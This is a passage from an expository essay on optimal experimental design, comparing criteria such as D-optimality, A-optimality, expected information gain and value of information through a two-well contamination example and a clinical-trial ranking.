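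The agreement between D-optimality and EIG follows from the entropy of a Gaussian distribution, which is a constant plus ½ log₂ of the determinant of its covariance matrix. In a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior covariance is (F + R)⁻¹, where R is the inverse of the prior covariance. It is the same whatever the data turn out to be, so no averaging over outcomes is needed:

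EIG = ½ log₂ det(prior covariance) − ½ log₂ det(posterior covariance)

The design affects only the second term, so maximizing EIG means minimizing the determinant of the posterior covariance, which is Bayesian D-optimality. With a vague prior or plenty of data, R hardly matters and classical D-optimality gives nearly the same design. If the prior standard deviation of each concentration is 10, the 15/15 split has an EIG of 9.55 bits, compared with 9.47 bits for the A-optimal 10/20 split.

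A strong prior changes the optimal allocation. If earlier work on nitrate is equivalent to 20 measurements, Bayesian D-optimality assigns 5 of the 30 new measurements to nitrate and 25 to fluoride, while Bayesian A-optimality assigns all 30 to fluoride. Chaloner and Verdinelli remark that some experimenters would dislike a design that takes no observations on one group, and that the results then depend entirely on the prior being right about that group.

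The agreement also holds only for models of this kind. *Adjoint-Compatible Surrogates of the Expected Information Gain for Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) notes that designs based on the Fisher information matrix may not maximize the information gained, whereas EIG remains valid for nonlinear models and non-Gaussian posteriors.

D-optimality has another equivalent, which concerns predictions. Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that it coincides with G-optimality, which minimizes the largest variance of a prediction anywhere in the region. Their theorem treats a design as a set of proportions, so it allows fractions of a measurement. Write M for the information matrix per measurement when the noise variance is 1. With equal noise everywhere, three statements are equivalent:

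- The design maximizes det M.
- The design minimizes the largest value of f(x)ᵀM⁻¹f(x) over the region.
- That largest value equals p, the number of parameters.

The last statement gives a quick way to check whether a design is optimal. If a straight line is fitted for x between −1 and 1 with half the measurements at each end, the prediction variance is 1 + x². This peaks at 2, the number of parameters, so the design is optimal. If a third of the measurements go to the middle and a third to each end, the variance is 1 + 1.5x², which peaks at 2.5, so that design is not optimal. *Optimal Experimental Design for the Polynomial Maximization Method* (2026) calls the theorem the cornerstone of the theory and says it underlies the algorithms that compute optimal designs.

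In Chaloner and Verdinelli's account, neither E-optimality nor G-optimality corresponds to a utility function, while D-optimality corresponds to three. Yet G-optimality and D-optimality pick the same designs, so someone who sees only the chosen design cannot tell whether the purpose was to learn the parameters or to avoid a very bad prediction.

The assumption of equal noise matters here, because minimizing the larger prediction variance in the two wells gives a 6/24 split. To recover the 15/15 split, one has to divide each variance by the noise variance of a single measurement in that well. This treats an error in fluoride as less serious because fluoride is hard to measure, which the people drinking the water have no reason to do.

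### Units can carry a preference

Suppose the laboratory now reports fluoride in milligrams per half-litre. This halves every fluoride figure, including the noise, so the variance of the fluoride estimate becomes 1/n₂. A-optimality now minimizes 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, and the A-optimal split moves from 10/20 to 15/15. The D-optimal split stays at 15/15 because the change divides the determinant by 4 for every design.

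Five measurements have moved from fluoride to nitrate, although the wells and the purpose of the study are the same. Changing the unit has the same effect as keeping the old one and giving squared errors in fluoride a quarter of their former weight. *Multiparameter Maximum Information States for Coherent Diffraction Measurements* (2026) treats D, A and E as members of one family of criteria and notes that only D is unaffected by the units of the parameters. Only the relative scale of the parameters matters, so multiplying the whole information matrix by a constant does not change which design any of the standard criteria selects.

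The problem comes from leaving B at its default, not from squared-error loss itself. If a health officer decides how much harm an error of one milligram per litre does for each substance, B can hold those weights. Changing the units then doesn't change the design, as long as B is converted too. Plain A-optimality in the original units gives equal weight to an error of one milligram per litre in nitrate and in fluoride, perhaps without anyone having considered whether the two are equally serious.

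Users of A-type criteria have ways of dealing with this. *Pseudo-Bayesian Optimal Designs for Fitting Fractional Polynomial Response Surface Models* (2025) prefers these criteria because experimenters usually want answers to specific questions, and uses explicit weights to give some parameters priority. For scattering experiments, *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (2026) expresses both unknowns as dimensionless numbers, which fixes their relative scale. This makes the comparison reproducible, but the scale still depends on which natural length or density someone chose to divide by.

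D-optimality ranks designs the same way whatever units the parameters are measured in, which is an advantage, especially when the parameters have no common measure. But the criterion also has a built-in preference, since halving the variance of the nitrate estimate counts exactly as much as halving the variance of the fluoride estimate, however large or small either variance already is. Someone who needs to know fluoride to within one milligram and already knows nitrate well enough would reject that weighting, whatever the units.

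### Fisher information gain

A more recent criterion shows what can go wrong when a default is easy to compute. Walker (2016), in *Bayesian information in an experiment and the Fisher information distance*, proposed measuring what an experiment teaches by the slopes of log densities. Prangle, in *High dimensional Bayesian experimental design*, sets out the reasoning step by step:

1. By Bayes' rule, the log posterior equals the log prior plus the log likelihood, minus the log of the overall probability of the data.
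2. Take the slope of each term with respect to the parameters. The last term does not depend on them, so it vanishes. This is convenient, because that term is the expensive one to compute.
3. The slope of the log posterior minus the slope of the log prior is therefore the slope of the log likelihood.
4. Square its length and average over the data. The result is the trace of the information matrix, tr F, the sum of its diagonal entries.

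This is the Fisher information gain, which Prangle and colleagues also obtain from Hyvärinen's score. That score uses only the derivatives of the log of the reported density. Rainforth and colleagues say the criterion has drawn recent interest because it is easy to estimate without the posterior.

In the example of the two wells, tr F is n₁ + n₂/4. Each nitrate measurement adds 1 and each fluoride measurement adds a quarter, with no diminishing returns, so the best design is 30/0. The criterion therefore favours more nitrate measurements long after fluoride has become the larger problem. The best design also depends on the units. If fluoride is expressed in milligrams per half-litre, every split ties, and if it is expressed in milligrams per quarter-litre, the best design is 0/30.

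*Properties of Fisher information gain for Bayesian design of experiments* (Overstall, 2020) shows that this happens in a broad class of models, not only in toy examples. In these models, the criterion is a sum of separate contributions from each measurement, so there is always a best design that makes every measurement at the same setting. If the contribution peaks at fewer settings than there are parameters, the model becomes unidentifiable, meaning that different parameter values predict the same data.

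In one of Overstall's examples, the response is θ₁ + θ₂x² plus noise, with x between −1 and 1. The criterion puts every measurement at −1 or 1, where x² is 1, so the data depend only on θ₁ + θ₂. No number of measurements can then separate the two parameters. In a logistic regression with five parameters, the criterion selects at most two distinct settings. In a model of how a drug enters and leaves the body over 24 hours, it places every sample at hour 24.

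Overstall notes, however, that if the experimenter's aim is Fisher information gain, and a Bayesian analysis with a proper prior follows, the posterior still exists and the design serves that aim. The problem arises when people with other aims use the criterion by default.

Prangle and colleagues fix the criterion with a game against an adversary. After the experimenter chooses a design, the adversary chooses how to scale and combine the parameters used to judge it, but cannot shrink or inflate everything at once. An experimenter who neglects fluoride now loses, because the adversary can choose units that magnify fluoride. The best design maximizes the determinant of the prior average of F, which gives 15/15 again for the two wells. The adversary makes no difference under the logarithmic score, so EIG already has the protection that the trace lacks.

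The trace criterion, which maximizes tr F, is more likely to be used unnoticed because it is sometimes mislabeled A-optimality. Huan and colleagues warn that A-optimality minimizes tr F⁻¹, which is not equivalent to maximizing tr F. But *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design in Machine Learning-Based Building Energy System* (2026) lists tr F as A-optimality among the criteria that its method could use. In the two-well example, minimizing tr F⁻¹ gives a 10/20 split, while maximizing tr F gives 30/0.

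### A loss that nobody held

A statistician may object that these losses were read into the classical criteria afterwards, and that people adopted the criteria because they could compute them, check them and trust them under modest assumptions. A good deal of evidence supports this. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem makes it easy to verify that a design is D-optimal. Chaloner and Verdinelli find A-optimality appealing because, with a standard prior, the best design can be found without knowing the noise variance. *Multiparameter Maximum Information States for Coherent Diffraction Measurements* introduces another criterion and gives as its main benefit that it reduces to a standard eigenvalue problem.

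Computational details that reflect no view about what is worth knowing can still change a design. *Optimal Experimental Design using Eigenvalue-Based Criteria with Pyomo.DoE* (2026), a study of design software, reports that the A-optimal calculation barely moved from its starting guess until the researchers applied a scaling factor of a million. The solution depended on that factor, although in theory an overall constant makes no difference.

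The reply is right about motives. One can also easily find a loss that fits a design after the fact. In the two wells, any split that measures both substances is A-optimal for some weighting of the errors. An equal split is optimal for a person who gives squared errors in nitrate four times the weight of those in fluoride, but a technician who just alternates between the wells would also produce it. Chaloner and Verdinelli describe a Minnesota laboratory that ran 54 similar drug experiments on mice, usually with six equally spaced doses and ten animals at each, because that was convenient. Inferring a loss function from these designs would tell us little about what the laboratory wanted.

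An implicit loss that nobody held should not count as a goal, because a goal is a preference that someone holds. But the fluoride estimate is just as poor whether the weighting came from a choice of units or from a deliberate decision. In software that recalculates the design after each batch of data, an unnoticed default continues to determine which well gets the measurements.

Showing experimenters the trade-off a criterion makes can reveal whether they hold the preference it implies. If an experimenter learns that reporting fluoride per half-litre has moved five measurements and then corrects the weights, they never held that preference. If they see the trade-off and keep the design, they have adopted the preference, whatever their original reason for the choice.

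The five criteria in the table depend only on how precise the estimates will be, so the preferences they express are epistemic. Experimenters with a practical goal can write it into the formula, where others can see it and object. Chaloner and Verdinelli also describe a utility by Verdinelli and Kadane (1992) that is a weighted sum of the information gained and the expected total response of the experimental subjects. In the comparison of new treatments with a control, a low enough prior opinion of the new treatments then leads to a design that gives them to nobody.

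## Choosing the hypotheses and the quantities to be learned

Every criterion for ranking designs requires an unknown, and in the example of the two wells somebody had already chosen nitrate and fluoride. EIG can't be calculated until someone specifies what the information is about. That is why dropping the coin from the target reversed the ranking of the village well test and the sealed box, although neither experiment had changed.

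Rainforth and colleagues point out that experimenters can choose nearly any quantity to learn about and define an EIG for it, including the location of a function's maximum, the output of an algorithm, or a future prediction. The definition requires only a way to simulate that quantity and the experiment's outcome together.

### Relabelling, merging and splitting

Relabelling the hypotheses one-to-one leaves expected information gain (EIG) unchanged, so a change of units does not affect the ranking of experiments. A change in how finely the hypotheses are divided can affect it.

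Suppose the well has a 50% chance of being contaminated, and any contamination comes from one of four equally likely strains of bacteria. A typing kit names the strain if there is one, but names one of the four at random if the water is clean. Every result leaves the probability of contamination at 50%, so the kit doesn't help in deciding whether to drink. If the target is "contaminated or clean", the kit's EIG is zero.

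Now suppose the target distinguishes the strains. The kit's result has 2 bits of entropy. Once the answer is known, the result has no entropy if the well is contaminated and 2 bits if it is clean, which averages to 1 bit. The kit's EIG is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

| Target | 90% test | Typing kit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contaminated or clean | 0.531 | 0 |
| Clean, or which of 4 strains | 0.531 | 1 |
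| Clean, or which of 16 strains | 0.531 | 2 |

The kit's score rises by half a bit each time the number of strains doubles, without limit. The 90% test stays at 0.531 bits because its result depends only on whether the water is contaminated. A longer list of strains would be useful to a microbiologist tracing an outbreak, but not to a villager deciding whether to drink the water. Merging answers can never raise an experiment's EIG, but it lowers some experiments' scores more than others, which can reverse their ranking.

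People who split an answer are also tempted to change the prior. If the villagers give each of five possibilities (clean and four strains) a probability of 20%, the prior probability of contamination rises from 50% to 80%. The EIG of the 90% test falls to 0.358 bits and that of the typing kit rises to 1.6 bits, although nobody has learned anything about the well.

A common reason for merging is to drop a nuisance quantity from the target. This is a quantity the model needs but nobody wants to learn for its own sake, such as the error rate of a test. It stays in the model, and Rainforth and colleagues advise updating beliefs about all the model's parameters after each result, because otherwise later designs won't use information already gathered.

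### Why broad targets favour trivia

Including everything in the target favors experiments with many possible results and little measurement noise, even though it singles out no question. This is because expected information gain (EIG) is then the uncertainty about the outcome minus the part due to noise. A yes/no test can't score more than 1 bit, even if many lives depend on the result, whereas a sharp photograph of a gravel path could score thousands of bits if the target includes the positions of the stones.

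Gains on independent questions also add up. A single look that reveals the coins in a hundred sealed boxes scores 100 bits, 188 times as much as the test of the well. Importance gives a question no such advantage, and many important questions are hard to measure because they concern rare events, the distant future or the insides of living people.

No scientist would include gravel among the quantities to be learned, but excluding it takes a judgment of relevance, as excluding the coin did. People in machine learning often skip that judgment and target the model's parameters by default.

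### Information about predictions

In active learning, a machine learning algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled, usually because labels are expensive. A popular rule, BALD, picks the example whose label has the highest EIG about the model's parameters. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) argue in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* that information about the parameters is often the wrong target, because people who train such models mostly want good predictions and don't care about the parameters.

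Their alternative is the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). Let x be the candidate example and y its unknown label. Let x\* be an example on which someone will later use the model, drawn at random from a distribution of such examples, and y\* its label. Then

EPIG(x) = average over x\* of [ H(y\* | x\*) − average over y of H(y\* | x\*, x, y) ]

The expression in brackets is the expected fall in uncertainty about one future prediction from learning the label of x. EPIG averages this over the predictions people will want. An earlier paper, *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), notes that EPIG is an EIG with a different target, and traces the idea to work by David MacKay in 1992. BALD and EPIG therefore have different targets but measure learning in the same way.

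Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that measurements can provide an unlimited amount of information about a model and almost none about what someone wants to predict. Their example is a model of an unknown curve in which the heights at two points are closely related if the points are near each other and almost independent if they are far apart. Someone wants to predict the curve between 0 and 1, but takes M measurements at the points M, 2M, and so on up to M². As M grows, the measurements become independent of one another and each adds about half a bit of information about the curve as a whole, so the total goes to infinity. But the information about the curve between 0 and 1 goes to zero, because even the nearest measurement gets farther away.

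The same thing happens in simulations. In a two-dimensional classification problem with 100,000 unlabelled examples and a budget of 50 labels, BALD did much worse than choosing examples at random, while EPIG did well. BALD tended to pick examples at the extremes, and it got worse as the pool grew because a bigger pool contains more unusual examples.

Bickford Smith and colleagues compared the accuracy of EPIG and BALD on three standard datasets with two kinds of model. EPIG beat BALD in some cases and matched it in others. The gap was widest when the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s but the pool contained images of all ten digits in equal numbers. The size of EPIG's advantage depends on how much irrelevant material the pool contains.

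EPIG kept most of its advantage on the digits when the researchers gave it no information about the final task and drew x\* from the pool. Targeting predictions therefore helps even when nobody knows exactly which predictions matter. But drawing x\* from the pool is still a choice of target, and it gives the most weight to the kinds of input that are most common in the pool.

*When, Where, How* (Frey, 2026) later tested how much of the benefit comes from the formula itself. It used pre-trained models for tabular data, which take labelled rows as input and predict the remaining labels without retraining. The parameters never change, so there is no posterior over them to narrow, but one can still calculate how a hypothetical label would change the predictions. Frey compared an EPIG rule based on this calculation with nine other rules on 20 datasets, usually with a limit of 100 labels. Each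 rule was scored by Cohen's kappa, which is accuracy corrected for chance agreement.

The EPIG rule had the highest average kappa, 0.578. This was 0.042 above random choice and 0.015 above the best of the established rules, which picks the rows where the model is closest to evenly split between two labels. Frey did not include EIG about parameters in the comparison. A much simpler rule, which finds the target rows where the model is least certain and labels their nearest neighbours, did about as well statistically with an eighth of the computation. Most of the gain seems to have come from focusing on the right targets, and little from measuring information exactly.

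### Goal-oriented design

Engineers have developed the same idea under the name of goal-oriented design. Let Z = g(θ) be the quantity that someone wants to know, calculated from the model's parameters θ. The score is the mutual information between Z and the outcome, and it obeys an inequality:

I(Z; y | d) ≤ I(θ; y | d)

An experiment can't provide more information about Z than about the parameters θ that determine Z. The two amounts are equal if each value of Z comes from only one value of θ, but they can differ greatly if many values of θ give the same Z. For linear models, *Goal-Oriented Optimal Design of Experiments for Large-Scale Bayesian Linear Inverse Problems* (2018) shows that maximizing information about the goal Z means minimizing the determinant of its posterior covariance, which is D-optimality applied to Z. If the goal is the nitrate concentration alone, this criterion gives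 the 30/0 split.

*Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to nonlinear models. *A Likelihood-Free Approach to Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2024) extends it to models that can only simulate data, and gives neural networks as an example of models whose parameters are abstract and of no direct interest.

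In *Variational Goal-Oriented Optimal Experimental Design for Mixed-Distribution Quantities of Interest*, Cheng, Huan and Pan (2026) apply the approach to ships, where the goal is to learn the fraction of time that a ship rolls beyond a safe angle. They first check it on a small problem with two independent unknowns, θ₁ and θ₂. The experimenter takes one noisy measurement, and the design is its direction, which determines whether it measures θ₁, θ₂ or any mixture of them. The goal is to learn how far θ₁ exceeds a threshold, counted as zero if it falls short.

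With their noise level, a measurement in any direction has an expected information gain (EIG) of about 1.6 bits about the parameters, so the usual criterion does not favor any direction. Information about the goal is highest for a measurement of θ₁ and exactly zero for a measurement of θ₂. An experimenter who targeted the parameters and broke the tie arbitrarily could use every measurement on θ₂.

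A narrower target isn't always better in practice. Gao, Fawkes and Sejdinovic (2025), in *Causal-EPIG*, study how to choose which patients' outcomes to look up when the aim is to estimate how much a treatment helps different kinds of people. Each patient either had the treatment or did not, so nobody ever observes the effect itself. They compare two targets:

- A focused target, the treatment effect τ(x\*), which is the expected difference between the outcomes with and without treatment for a person of type x\*.
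- A broader target, the pair of outcomes that the person would have with and without treatment.

Both targets generally beat the alternatives, including rules based on information about parameters. The focused target gave the largest average improvement on synthetic data, but the broader one did particularly well on two noisier benchmarks built from real medical trials. Gao and colleagues conclude that the best target depends on the model and the data, even when the aim is always an accurate estimate of the treatment effect. If the model were exact and only one measurement remained, there would be little reason to target anything but the effect. With approximate models and many rounds, it can be better to learn the outcomes with and without treatment, and estimate the effect from those.

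An experimenter who has named the goal also has to decide how much different errors about it matter. *Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) criticizes standard goal-oriented criteria for ignoring risk, and gives more weight to the outcomes that would be worst for a decision.

### Experiments that could refute every hypothesis

EIG uses only the model's probabilities, so a result that the model rules out adds nothing to an experiment's EIG. Suppose the villagers know that the well is contaminated and list two possible sources, a septic tank and a farm. If both hypotheses imply that the water contains no lead, a lead test has only one possible result under the model, and its EIG is zero. If the real source is a corroding pipe, the test would refute both hypotheses, yet its EIG is the same as that of doing nothing.

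If someone adds the pipe to the list with a prior probability of 5%, and a corroding pipe always releases lead, the same test scores 0.286 bits. The score depends on whether anyone thought of the pipe, regardless of whether the list came from a textbook, a committee or a language model. Adding "something else" to the list doesn't solve the problem, because the calculation needs the probability of finding lead if the source is something else, and somebody has to make that number up.

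Optimal designs can leave out the measurements that would show that the model is wrong. The D-optimal design for a straight line, for example, has half the measurements at each end of the range. A line can always pass through two averages, so no data from this design could reveal that the true relationship is a curve. Measurements in the middle could, but they score lower because the score is calculated on the assumption that the relationship is a straight line.

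Rainforth and colleagues accept that EIG is only as good as the model, and call this dependence arguably unavoidable because the experimenter is reasoning about data that don't exist yet. They say a rule of thumb may work better when nobody can build an accurate model. Frey's results support this advice. For the first 40 or so labels, when the model's predictions were still poor, the best rule combined uncertainty with spreading the labels out. The EPIG rule overtook it only after about 60 labels.

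Shah and Kartik (2026), in *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?*, address the problem with a program called CARTOGRAPH. They note that Bayesian design assumes the prior includes the truth, and that methods for choosing between rival models assume one of them is right. CARTOGRAPH chooses experiments that separate the models in a library, names a winner when one model is far enough ahead, and retracts the claim if the winner fits the data too badly. The retraction step is the main novelty, since the program's selection rule found the best next experiment only slightly more often than EIG did (65% of trials compared with 63%, in a benchmark with eight unknown dimensions).

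To test that step, Shah and Kartik used a library of three models of how the body absorbs and eliminates a drug taken by mouth. They then simulated three mechanisms that no model in the library can represent:

- The rate at which the body clears the drug changes over time.
- Elimination saturates, so it can't keep up with high concentrations.
- Some of the drug passes from the liver back into the gut and is absorbed again.

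A fourth simulation, the control, used a slightly altered version of a model from the library. After each round, the program calculated the best model's misfit as a fraction of the size of the data's main features. A misfit above 0.25 triggered a retraction.

In all three outside cases, the program selected a winning model within the first two rounds and later dropped it. The misfits were 0.340, 0.260 and 0.325, compared with 0.134 for the control, where the program never dropped its winner. A check based on the winning model's uncertainty stayed below the threshold in every case, because a wrong model can have very low uncertainty in its predictions.

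Shah and Kartik call this benchmark deliberately small, and its results are sensitive to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.30, the program would have accepted a wrong model for the saturating drug, and with 0.35 it would have accepted a wrong model in all three cases. They also audited 40 positive claims by A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory. The misfit check flagged all 4 claims that a later manual analysis found inconclusive, but it also flagged 4 of the 36 that the analysis confirmed, so half of its flags were false alarms.

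The retractions came from a check that is separate from the selection rule. The rule did not make the program look for evidence against the whole library. Someone also had to decide how much misfit to allow, which requires weighing false alarms against missed errors.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and the choice of an experiment

Philosophers have argued about that kind of decision since the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make ethical judgments as part of doing science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner argued that we should be more certain that a drug is free of a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of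 defects.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept them, and leave the decisions to others. One hypothesis can bear on many decisions, and an error can do more harm in some than in others, so a scientist can't apply a single standard of evidence on everyone's behalf. In the village, a 10% chance of contamination might be low enough for watering a field but far too high for filling a baby's bottle, and a chemist who reports that probability lets each user decide.

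Rudner had anticipated this reply, and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. This seems right. A chemist can be 90% confident that the water is clean without accepting a further hypothesis about that confidence. But in practice scientists make yes/no decisions when they round numbers, discard outliers and settle on a model, so Jeffrey's answer works best for an idealized scientist with a complete prior.

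Even that idealized scientist can't use Jeffrey's reply when choosing an experiment, for the same reason that Lindley's defence of the posterior didn't settle which data to collect. Reporting 10% leaves every user free to combine the number with their own judgement of how much each error matters, but running one experiment rules out another if the budget can't cover both. Splitting the budget doesn't avoid the problem, because the choice between 15/15 and 10/20 in the two wells already depended on how much each error matters.

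Jeffrey's defender could suggest instead that the scientist draw up a table with the EIG of each experiment for each target and leave the choice to whoever pays. This is good practice because it keeps the scientist's own preferences largely out of the calculation, and it works for an adviser whose client makes the choice. But anyone who runs the experiment, or builds a machine to run it without being asked, needs a target as well as the table. Somebody also has to decide which targets to include in the table.

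### Values in the question and bias in the answer

A standard defence is that values may guide the choice of question as long as they don't affect the answer. A health officer who tests the well because people drink from it hasn't made a "clean" result any more likely. Bayesian probability supports this defence. As long as observing doesn't change the thing observed, the possible posteriors average to the prior. So an officer who badly wants the well to be clean can't find an honest test that they expect, on average, to raise their probability that it is clean.

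This is a strong argument, and it answers people who think that an interest in the question must corrupt the result. But it relies on the model being right. Suppose a response is really x², and someone fits a straight line to almost noiseless measurements. Measuring at −1 and 1 gives a slope of about zero, so x appears to make no difference, while measuring at 0 and 1 gives a slope of about 1. When the model is wrong, the choice of where to measure can determine the answer, and anyone who knew about the curve could choose a design that gave the conclusion they wanted.

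The defence also covers only the questions that somebody asks. A manufacturer might publish many honest, unbiased studies of whether its product works and run none on whether it causes harm. Each study would pass the test of neutrality, but because the manufacturer chose the questions to suit its interests, its customers would know a great deal about the benefits and almost nothing about the dangers.

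### A universal prior as neutral ground

Some people hope to avoid choosing hypotheses by including all of them. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over every pattern that a computer program can produce. Each program gets a weight of about 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight, and simple hypotheses start with higher probabilities. Every computable hypothesis gets some probability, which in principle solves the problem of the missing pipe.

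But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Suppose two yes/no questions, A and B, each have a perfect test. In one language, the programs for the two answers to A are equally long, while those for B differ by 3 bits. The prior is then 50/50 for A and 8 to 1 for B, so the test of A scores 1 bit and the test of B scores 0.503. In another language, the programs for B might be equally long and those for A differ by 3 bits, so the test of B would score higher.

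Defenders reply that changing the language changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, because one can always write a translator from one language to the other. With enough data, the evidence outweighs this difference and predictions converge. This theorem is a good reason not to worry much about the language when the system doesn't choose its data. It is less reassuring when the system uses the prior to choose which data to collect. If the language makes one answer to question A look nearly certain, tests of A have an EIG close to zero, so a system that ranks experiments by EIG keeps choosing others, and the evidence that would correct the prior may take a very long time to arrive.

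A universal prior doesn't supply a target either. If the target is "which program is the true one", it includes every computable detail of the world, even the arrangement of gravel. It can also include the results of coin tosses. If the hypothesis says only that the coin is fair, a toss scores zero. But the same uncertainty can be described as a mixture of deterministic programs, each of which fixes the result of every toss. Learning a result then eliminates half of the weight, so the toss scores 1 bit. The score therefore depends on which description is used, even though both make identical predictions.

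Nobody can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly, so any working version needs a limit on the length or running time of the programs. Such limits restrict the hypotheses again, and people have to choose the limits with some idea of which regularities are worth being able to find.

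## Value of information and the costs, limits and decisions people specify

Someone who knows which decision an experiment is for can score the experiment by how much it would improve that decision. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is such a score. It is not presented as neutral, because its formula includes a practical goal as a payoff. Raiffa and Schlaifer took their inspector's payoffs as known, but in practice people have to specify them, along with the available acts, the costs, and the limits on what an experiment may do. Changing any of these inputs can change which experiment ranks first.

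### Putting a price on an experiment

Write u(a, θ) for the payoff of act a when the truth is θ, and let maxₐ stand for the value under the best available act. Then

EVSI(d) = average over y of [ maxₐ E(u(a, θ) | y, d) ] − maxₐ E(u(a, θ))

Take experiment 2 from the earlier example, which answers question A correctly 90% of the time. Suppose a correct call on A pays 1 and a wrong call pays 0. The calculation has five steps:

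1. Find the best act now. With A at 50%, either call has an expected payoff of 0.50.
2. Find the best act after each possible result. Following the test gives an expected payoff of 0.90, whichever answer it returns.
3. Average over the results, which gives 0.90.
4. Subtract the payoff in step 1. The EVSI is 0.40.
5. Deduct the cost, in the same units as the payoff. At a cost of 0.10 the experiment is worth 0.30, and at a cost of 0.50 it loses 0.10.

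Experiment 1 answers question B but leaves the best decision on A at 0.50, so its EVSI is zero. Ranking the experiments by EVSI therefore reverses their ranking by expected information gain (EIG) about both questions. If each costs 0.50, neither is worth running. EIG alone can't show this, because it is never negative and doesn't include costs.

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the same calculation for an experiment that reveals the truth:

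EVPI = average over θ of [ maxₐ u(a, θ) ] − maxₐ E(u(a, θ))

For question A, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. No experiment can be worth more than the EVPI, so people can reject a project that costs more than that before designing it.

Howard (1966), in *Information Value Theory*, argued that no theory based only on probabilities could describe how much an uncertainty matters to a decision-maker. His example is a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the company bids less than the lowest rival, it wins the contract and earns its bid minus its cost.

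| What the company learns first | Best bid | Expected profit | Value of learning it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.25 | 27/96 | |
| Its own cost | 1 plus half the cost | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The rival bid | Just below it, or no bid if it is under 0.50 | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | Just below the rival bid, if that covers the cost | 56/96 | 29/96 |

If the cost and the rival bid are measured to the nearest hundredth, learning the cost provides about 6.6 bits and learning the rival bid about 7.6. Yet the rival bid is worth 27 times as much, because the company can use it to control whether it wins. Unlike bits about independent quantities, these values don't add. Knowing both numbers is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, so the company can't value information about each number on its own.

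### When free information helps

EVSI before costs is never negative. This result is called Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is equally correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the theorem in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

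Suppose someone would choose act a₀ without the observation. After any result they can still choose a₀, and they will switch only if another act then has a higher expected payoff. Their expected payoff is therefore at least that of a₀ after every result, and so also on average. The average payoff of sticking with a₀ equals its expected payoff before the observation, because the possible posteriors average to the prior. The expected gain from observing is zero only if a single act is best, or tied for best, after every possible result.

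Since the proof works for any payoff, a company that wants profit and a village that wants clean water both have reason to accept free information. A system that gathers information therefore need not have an epistemic goal. But the theorem depends on several conditions:

- The observation costs nothing, and it changes neither the state of the world nor what each act is worth in each state.
- The person updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the act with the highest expected payoff.
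- The person has precise probabilities and precise payoffs, and the payoffs stay the same after the observation.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. This reader should refuse a free summary that names the villain, because the reader's epistemic goal is to stay uncertain for a while. In another case, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes someone would pick without evidence and puts a dollar in that box. A note that identifies the full box with 90% reliability then lowers the expected payoff from $1 to $0.90, because anyone who reads the note will follow it.

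Wheeler describes the usual reply, that learning has a hidden downside in such exceptions. This works for the novel, where the summary destroys something the reader values. It is less convincing for the boxes, where reading the note takes away only the choice that the psychologist had predicted.

Imprecise beliefs or desires cause a more practical problem. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem does not extend to people with such beliefs or desires, given the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. Villagers who can only say that drinking contaminated water is between 10 and 1,000 times as bad as closing a clean well therefore can't rely on the theorem. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) likewise find that information can have negative value, depending on a person's attitude to ambiguity.

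### A ranking of 24 clinical trials

Health economists use EVSI to decide which trials should get public money. In *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective*, Breeze, Pidd and colleagues (2025) used it to compare 24 possible trials of SWiM, an online self-help programme for people who have just finished a weight-loss programme. The trials would inform the decision on whether the UK's National Health Service (NHS) should offer SWiM. They covered every combination of six patient groups, two durations and two sample sizes. The table gives the results for the two-year trials with 2,000 participants, which would each cost about £2.57 million.

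| Programme the patients had completed | EVSI per person | Eligible people per year | EVSI over ten years | After deducting the trial's cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes prevention | £29.39 | 53,000 | £13.41m | £10.84m |
| Behavioural weight management | £20.58 | 18,323 | £3.25m | £0.68m |
| Any of the five | £20.47 | 89,742 | £15.81m | £13.24m |
| Diabetes remission | £20.15 | 960 | £0.17m | −£2.40m |
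| Specialist weight management | £16.12 | 5,446 | £0.76m | −£1.81m |
| Digital weight management | £14.16 | 14,268 | £1.74m | −£0.83m |

The diabetes prevention trial is worth the most per person, but the trial that recruits from all five programmes is worth more once the number of people is included. The behavioural, combined and remission trials are worth almost the same per person, yet one makes a large net gain, one barely covers its cost, and one loses £2.4 million. Half of the 24 designs were worth more than they cost.

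The value of information per person was highest for people leaving the diabetes prevention programme, where the decision was closest. For them, SWiM had the lowest expected benefit and a 65% chance of being cost-effective. For the digital programme, SWiM had the highest expected benefit and an 80% chance of being cost-effective, so a trial was less likely to change the decision.

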